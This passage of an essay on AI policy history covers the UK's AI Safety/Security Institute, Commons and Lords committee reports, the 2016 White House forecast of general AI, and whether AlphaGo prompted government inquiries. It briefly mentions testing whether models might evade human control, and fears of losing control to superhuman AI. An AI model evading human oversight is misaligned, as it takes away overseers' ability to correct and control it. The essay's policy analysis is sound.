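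This changed in 2023. In April, five months after ChatGPT's release, ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. It became the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute employs technical specialists who test whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether the models might evade human control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. The institute continued to study loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million alignment research programme.

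In December 2025 the institute published a report on trends in what advanced models could do. The report is closer to the milestone reports imagined in Washington in 2016 than anything the American subcommittee published. The institute is less like the commission MPs had proposed, which was to include philosophers, lawyers and members of the public.

Parliament also paid more attention to the possibility that AI threatened human life. In 2016 a Commons committee had quoted a warning on the subject without comment. The same committee had complained about the robotics council, which Greg Clark had promised as science minister but which never met. Clark later chaired the committee's successor, which began an inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022. Its interim report in August 2023 listed the threat to human life as the last of 12 challenges. The committee told the government that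 if such a threat was possible, its policy had to provide protection.

The committee wanted ministers to announce an AI bill in November 2023, but they did not. Its final report came out in May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for an election. By then the committee was worried that the AI Safety Institute, which depended on companies giving it access voluntarily, had been unable to test some companies' models before release. It asked the government to name any company that had refused. The Labour government elected that July promised legal requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill to create them by the end of 2025.

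In February 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported that the government's approach to language models had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, at the expense of the opportunities. In 2018 the Lords had little reason to consider whether ministers were paying too much attention to catastrophic risks.

### Was general AI decades away?

The 2016 White House report put general AI at least decades away, and its covering letter called it very unlikely within 20 years. Neither forecast can be confirmed before 2036, but both could be refuted sooner if general AI arrived, which had not happened by December 2026. The best models could then write complex software, solve open problems in mathematics and do many kinds of office work, often faster than specialists. But they also failed at many projects that a competent professional could finish, so they did not match people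 across the full range of cognitive tasks.

The forecast nevertheless looks too slow. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace's team repeated its survey of AI researchers, this time with 2,778 participants. Their combined answers gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. That is a harder standard than the White House's definition of general AI, which only required machines to match people. Yet the researchers gave it a 10 percent chance within four years, about the highest probability that "very unlikely" could reasonably describe for the whole period to 2036.

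By late 2026 some forecasting groups expected AI to equal the best human experts at almost all mental work within a year or two. They may be wrong, as most people who predicted general AI within 20 years have been. But earlier optimists usually extrapolated from programs that did one thing well, while forecasters in 2026 could point to single systems that did many things well. If general AI arrives by 2030, the White House's forecast will have been wrong by at least six years, even on its most cautious reading.

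One of the reasons behind the forecast has already proved wrong. The Committee on Technology thought each application needed its own methods, but the transformer turned out to work for most language tasks and many image tasks. Companies built broadly capable systems largely by making one kind of model bigger and training it on more data. This was close to extending narrow AI, which the committee had considered unpromising.

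### What the monitors would have reported

Researchers had given the White House three kinds of AI milestone to watch for, and many relevant developments followed between 2017 and 2026.

| Milestone suggested in 2016 | What a monitor could have reported | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A system applies what it has learned to new tasks | A Google system translated between Japanese and Korean after learning only to translate each to and from English | November 2016 |
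| One method replaces several | Researchers adapted the transformer from translation to most other language tasks | 2017–2020 |
| One system handles broad, loosely defined tasks | OpenAI's GPT-3 attempted many written tasks after seeing a few examples, and GPT-4 did far more of them well | 2020–2023 |
| A robot matches a person at all routine housework | Not reached by late 2026 | None |

The first entry came a month after the White House report and was almost the report's own example, but it was a modest result that a sensible official might have ignored. By the summer of 2020 the case was much stronger. GPT-3 could move from one task to another without retraining, so it was hard to maintain that every application required its own method. A careful monitor could then have reported clear progress on all three kinds of milestone, although there was still no useful household robot.

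The subcommittee probably would not have written such a report in time. Its members were responsible for the National Science and Technology Council's 2019 research plan, which appeared four months after OpenAI introduced GPT-2. That model had learned only to predict the next word in a text, yet it could attempt translation and summaries. The plan described much of the field's progress as coming from "specialized, well-defined tasks". This was true, and GPT-2 was a poor translator, but monitoring gives little warning if it reports new abilities only once they work well.

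In its 2023 plan, published six months after ChatGPT became famous, the National Science and Technology Council acknowledged the change, mentioning GPT-4 and other systems "with skills that might begin to resemble intelligence within certain domains".

Regular surveys of researchers, which the 2016 officials also recommended, would have shown the change even later. In Grace's 2016 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at everything by about 2061. The forecast was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. A government relying on these averages would have concluded that little changed between 2016 and 2022, although the technical milestones were being reached during those years.

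The 2016 officials also warned, correctly, that competition could make companies secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and the details of its training, citing competition as well as safety. Monitoring would have been easiest while companies still published most of what they did, but the government published no milestone reports in those years. A report in 2020 would have given officials a reason to revise the forecast and fund the long-term safety research that their plan already described.

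## Did AlphaGo prompt the workshops and inquiries?

The Commons inquiry opened a week after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, and Felten announced the White House workshops six weeks after that. The Lords appointed their committee in June 2017, about a month after AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. The timing is consistent with AlphaGo having prompted this work, but "prompted" could mean three different things, each of which needs its own evidence.

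| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo caused the work to exist | Organisers gave it as their reason and had shown little interest in AI before | Organisers had plans before January 2016, or had other reasons that were strong enough on their own |
| AlphaGo affected when the work began | Organisers made a sudden decision in March 2016 or brought an event forward | Preparations were already on course for the same dates |
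| AlphaGo shaped what the documents said | A question, argument or recommendation depends on it | The authors left it out, or could have used another example just as well |

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, but the win did not become public until January 2016, so AlphaGo can't have influenced anything officials had decided by the start of that month. The paper in *Nature* might have influenced a decision made in February, but the result of the match against Lee could not have, because the match had not yet been played.

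### Why the dates prove little

The Commons inquiry could have opened in the month after the match by coincidence, because the match was only one of many events that could have looked like a trigger afterwards. Microsoft's chatbot Tay embarrassed the company later in March 2016, for example, and at the end of June the public learned of a fatal crash in a Tesla that was steering itself. Suppose that rising interest in AI had made an inquiry certain at some point in 2016 or 2017, and that every month was equally likely. The chance of its opening in the month after the match would be one in 24. But if there were a dozen such events over the two years, all at least a month apart, half of all possible opening dates would fall in the month after one of them.

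The advances in machine learning that allowed DeepMind to build AlphaGo also improved translation, image recognition and driverless cars, which gave governments other reasons to take an interest in AI. The workshops could therefore have followed the match without being caused by it.

The timing across countries is more suggestive than any single date. SPRi, a South Korean institute for software policy, lists a Japanese council on AI strategy that began work in April 2016 and a Chinese AI plan from that May. South Korea, the United States and the UK's House of Commons also took up AI, making five countries in three months. Either a shared shock, such as AlphaGo, or a shared trend would explain the cluster.

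The evidence of AlphaGo's influence is much stronger in South Korea. Two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced that her government would invest about $860 million in AI by 2020. According to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*, she said that "thanks to the 'AlphaGo shock,' we have learned the importance of AI". Her statement isn't conclusive, since a politician has an incentive to connect new spending with an event the whole country has just watched, and officials may already have planned some of the investment. But if AlphaGo had been decisive in Washington or London, one would hope to find a similar statement there.

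### What the American organisers planned and remembered

In the text of his announcement that Robohub reproduced, Felten did not say that AlphaGo prompted the workshops. He attributed the excitement about AI to "a series of breakthroughs in the research community and industry", without naming any. He connected AI to Obama's existing programmes, including the Precision Medicine Initiative, the Cancer Moonshot and TechHire, which trained people for technology jobs.

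He gave his reasons more fully after he left government. In Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017), an interviewer asked about the purpose of the AI reports. Felten first said that companies such as Google and IBM were calling AI the most important subject they were working on. He then mentioned laboratory advances on tasks that had seemed far off 15 or 20 years earlier, such as image recognition, translation and self-driving cars. Finally, he cited the fear, raised by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among others, that people might build a machine of superhuman intelligence and lose control of their future.

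This is the best evidence about the White House's motives, because Felten had led the initiative and was speaking only about a year after it started. AlphaGo would have been an easy example for a general audience, so its absence counts against it having been the main reason. This is not conclusive, because Go also fits his description of a task that had once seemed far off, and he may have chosen examples with more obvious practical uses.

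Felten described the concern about superhuman machines as an "idea being in the air" and spoke of an institutional sense that the government should look into it. This suggests that interest built up gradually. There is also stronger evidence that the public debate about long-term risk prompted the White House's work than that AlphaGo did, because Felten, who was in charge of the work, named that debate as a reason.

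His account is less helpful about dates. He told Princeton University that he arrived at the White House at about the time the government discovered a large theft of its personnel records, in spring 2015, and that the AI initiative began while he was there. OSTP could therefore have decided to hold workshops at any time over a period of about a year, most of it before the match.

OSTP's arrangements suggest that planning started before the match ended. By 3 May it had dates and university or non-profit partners for four events, one of which had five themes and the support of two companies. It had also arranged for a new subcommittee of officials from across the government to meet the following week. OSTP could have done all this in the seven weeks after Lee's defeat, but that would have been quick for a small staff with many other duties. Even if OSTP started earlier, the match could have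 persuaded it to hold more events or to announce them sooner.

Terah Lyons, another OSTP official, worked on the AI reports and emphasised Obama's personal interest in the work in an interview with the accounting and consulting firm EY (2018). His interest would help to explain why a small office could get so many agencies to take part. But Lyons's remark doesn't explain what first interested him, so it doesn't rule out AlphaGo.

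People outside the government looked for an explanation at the time. FedScoop cited recent public comments about an apocalyptic threat from learning machines as context for the announcement. On LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about advanced AI, a reader in the discussion *White House announces a series of workshops on AI* asked whether there had been a big news story. The reply listed Nick Bostrom's book, articles on the blog *Wait But Why*, Musk's involvement and the Future of Life Institute's open letter, but not AlphaGo. These were guesses, and people on that forum were especially likely to think of books and letters about AI risk. Still, they show that an informed observer could find the workshops unsurprising without thinking of AlphaGo's match, which had ended only weeks before.

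### What Parliament had planned

In its 2016 report, the Commons committee said it opened the inquiry because the government had failed to produce a statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. This is stronger evidence than a later recollection would be, because the committee made the decision and explained it at the time.

The match is also unlikely to have been the original cause. Only 13 days passed between AlphaGo's first game against Lee and the start of the inquiry. In that time, the committee would have had to choose AI for its evidence checks, write to the government, learn that no statement was coming and agree the terms of a new inquiry. Committees rarely move that fast, and government departments almost never do. The committee therefore probably wrote to the government before the match, although it could have done so after the news about Fan Hui in January.

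The committee also had earlier reasons to be interested, including its own work on big data and the government's robotics strategy. AlphaGo's victory might have made MPs keener to turn a routine request into a full inquiry, but their stated reason does not depend on it.

AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in late May 2017, too late to affect the Lords' choice of AI as a subject for a temporary committee. Members suggest subjects for these committees well in advance, and the Liaison Committee recommends a few for the coming session. It had recommended AI before Parliament dissolved on 3 May, although the House did not appoint the AI committee until 29 June.

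The victory over Lee was more than a year old by then. It may have helped make AI familiar to the peers who proposed and approved the committee, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it prompted them to act, and it is equally true of many other events in the same period.

### Where AlphaGo appears in the documents

"Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" does not mention AlphaGo. In its short history of the field, the National Science and Technology Council included the chess computer Deep Blue, the quiz-show winner Watson, the Pentagon project behind Siri and the driverless cars of the 2000s. Holdren and Megan Smith used image recognition as their example of machines surpassing people. The closest the report comes to mentioning AlphaGo is the phrase "playing strategic games" in a list of uses for narrow AI.

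The omission is striking because the report could naturally have mentioned the match in several places. It says that progress since 2010 had surprised AI experts, and AlphaGo was an excellent example. It also warns against assuming that a machine that does one task well is close to general intelligence, but its examples of misplaced optimism are predictions about chess and translation. An official who thought AlphaGo was the reason for the report would probably have mentioned it at least once.

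NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, released the same day, does mention AlphaGo, in support of several arguments. It lists Go as the latest task on which AI had surpassed people, after chess in 1997, trivia in 2011, Atari games in 2013, and image and speech recognition in 2015. The task force used this list to suggest that such milestones were arriving faster and that machine learning was replacing handwritten rules.

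Elsewhere, the task force paired AlphaGo with Watson as examples of narrow AI. People had called both systems "superhuman", but engineers would have to rebuild much of either one before it could do anything else. This passage supports the argument that general AI would need a long research effort. In a footnote, the task force noted that AlphaGo combined deep learning with a search method from the 1980s, which was based on an idea from the 1940s. That history fits the plan's case for long-term public funding. The footnote also wrongly describes Lee as the reigning world champion.

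The task force also wrote that a Go master may have played only a few thousand games, whereas a person would need hundreds of years to play as many as AlphaGo did in training. It used this comparison to argue that researchers should look for methods that learn from fewer examples. "Hundreds of years" was an understatement, because AlphaGo's value network alone used positions from 30 million games of self-play, which would take a person more than 8,000 years to play at ten games a day.

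All these passages support research to make AI more capable, and none is in the plan's strategy on safety. Most would work without AlphaGo. The list of milestones would have been almost as impressive had it ended in 2015, Watson could represent narrow AI by itself, and programs that play Atari games could also illustrate that AI needs far more practice than people do. AlphaGo improved the plan's examples but did not obviously change its priorities.

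The Commons committee similarly used AlphaGo as an example of a system that could not explain its decisions. The committee would have been just as concerned about transparency without the match, because doctors and patients already had reason to want explanations from medical software. The subjects on which it had invited evidence did not depend on AlphaGo either.

AAAI warned OSTP against reading general intelligence into successes like AlphaGo's. AlphaGo is also a good example of the kind of progress that Michael Wooldridge described to the Lords as narrow. Scientists could use the same achievement to argue both that AI was advancing quickly and that general AI remained a long way off. The second argument had more influence in the official documents.

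### Other reasons to act

Commercial progress probably mattered most to the White House, and it was well under way before AlphaGo became public. NITRD reported that the number of journal articles mentioning deep learning rose sixfold between 2013 and 2015, and that investment in new AI companies quadrupled between 2013 and 2014. The main October report quoted the heads of Google and IBM on the importance of AI to their companies. Google's Sundar Pichai made his remark on an earnings call in October 2015, three months before AlphaGo was announced, which fits the motive Felten described.

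The clearest administrative link is to earlier White House work on data policy. The National Science and Technology Council said its AI report built on three earlier White House reports on big data. The last of these, on algorithms and civil rights, came out in May 2016, the same week as Felten's announcement. The White House had been working on discrimination by software since 2014, so a workshop on AI and the law was an obvious next step. This history does less to explain the workshop on safety and control.

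Driverless cars gave officials a practical reason to learn about AI. Anthony Foxx announced the proposed budget for automated vehicles on 14 January 2016, two weeks before DeepMind's paper appeared, so AlphaGo did not prompt it. But the transportation department could have written rules for cars without a wider AI initiative, so driverless cars explain the detailed case study in the October report better than they explain the workshops as a whole.

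Concern about jobs is a stronger candidate because it spanned the whole economy. The White House's National Economic Council co-hosted two of the workshops, and MPs began their call for evidence with jobs and skills. Frey and Osborne had published their estimate of the jobs at risk from automation more than two years before AlphaGo became public. AlphaGo added little direct evidence that jobs were at risk, though it may have made it easier to imagine machines doing skilled mental work.

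The Commons committee's emphasis on skills and robotics suggests that industrial strategy was at least as important in Britain. By early 2017 ministers had identified AI and robotics as a priority for industry and asked Wendy Hall and a colleague to review how Britain could develop its AI companies. These decisions gave peers an active government policy to examine at about the time the Lords were choosing subjects for new committees.

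Fear of advanced AI attracted attention in both countries but did not determine the agenda. Felten named it as a motive and MPs raised it at their first hearing, but none of the three calls for evidence included a question that named general AI.

AlphaGo's role is compatible with all of these explanations. Google owned DeepMind, so the match gave officials another reason to believe what technology companies were telling them. It was also a vivid example of the laboratory progress that Felten mentioned, and it made warnings about machines outthinking people seem less far-fetched. An official who had wanted to hold workshops since the previous autumn would probably have found colleagues more receptive in late March 2016, though the workshops might have taken place without AlphaGo.

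### China's 2017 plan

The case for AlphaGo's influence is stronger in China. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. Go comes from China, and the Chinese player Ke Jie had lost to AlphaGo two months before the plan was published.

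The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI thought Lee Sedol's defeat had made a profound impression on politicians. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor and former head of Google China, later popularised the description of AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into spending more on science.

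The professors' testimony is valuable because they had dealt with officials, but the newspaper did not name them, and they were describing other people's reactions. Kai-Fu Lee knew the Chinese technology industry well, but he was interpreting events afterwards. Neither source is as direct as Park's statement in South Korea, and the plan does not credit AlphaGo.

AlphaGo did not start Chinese AI policy either. The Chinese plan of May 2016 that SPRi lists was a three-year programme under "Internet Plus", a policy for spreading internet technology through the economy. The State Council had launched Internet Plus in July 2015 and had already included AI in it. The match may still have made AI a higher priority and encouraged the government to set more ambitious goals.

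The White House reports came out five months after the May 2016 programme, so they cannot have influenced it, but they could have influenced the 2017 plan. The plan's introduction said that the major developed countries were treating AI as a national strategy and publishing plans for it, and the American documents were among the most prominent of these. SPRi put the three White House reports first in a list of national plans, which it presented as a competition between countries. Policy analysts in East Asia were evidently reading the reports as part of that competition, whether or not the White House had intended them that way.

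This evidence is circumstantial. The Chinese and American plans both cover basic research, training, standards and safety, but most national research plans would. The Chinese plan also set dates and economic targets, which the White House had avoided. The American reports are therefore more likely to have added to a sense of urgency in Beijing than to have served as a model for Chinese officials. If AlphaGo also added to that urgency, it may eventually have affected Washington more through China than directly, because American officials later pointed to China's ambitions when they argued for spending on AI.

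### How much AlphaGo mattered in each case

AlphaGo is very unlikely to be the reason the White House held the workshops, with a chance of perhaps one in 20, given the reasons Felten listed and the work already under way on data and cars. It is more likely to have affected their timing, at perhaps one in four, because nobody has established when OSTP decided to hold them. OSTP's emails from the winter of 2015–16 might settle this, and the office is subject to freedom of information requests. The research plan used examples from AlphaGo, but there is no sign that AlphaGo changed a recommendation in any of the three reports.

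AlphaGo is about as unlikely to have caused the Commons inquiry as the White House workshops, and the evidence is better for the Commons because the committee published its reason. AlphaGo may have affected the inquiry's timing, but this is less likely than in Washington because the committee had probably written to the government before the match. The most useful missing fact is the date of that letter. A 2015 date would rule AlphaGo out as the original cause, but if the committee wrote in February 2016, the news of AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui could have prompted it. AlphaGo had little effect on the report, mostly limited to one illustration.

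AlphaGo almost certainly did not determine the date of the Lords inquiry. It may have been one of many things that made AI seem worth a committee of its own, but confidence on that point should be only moderate, since there is little direct evidence of why individual peers supported the subject. The government's industrial policy is a better explanation, because ministers were making decisions about AI in the same months that the Lords chose the subject.
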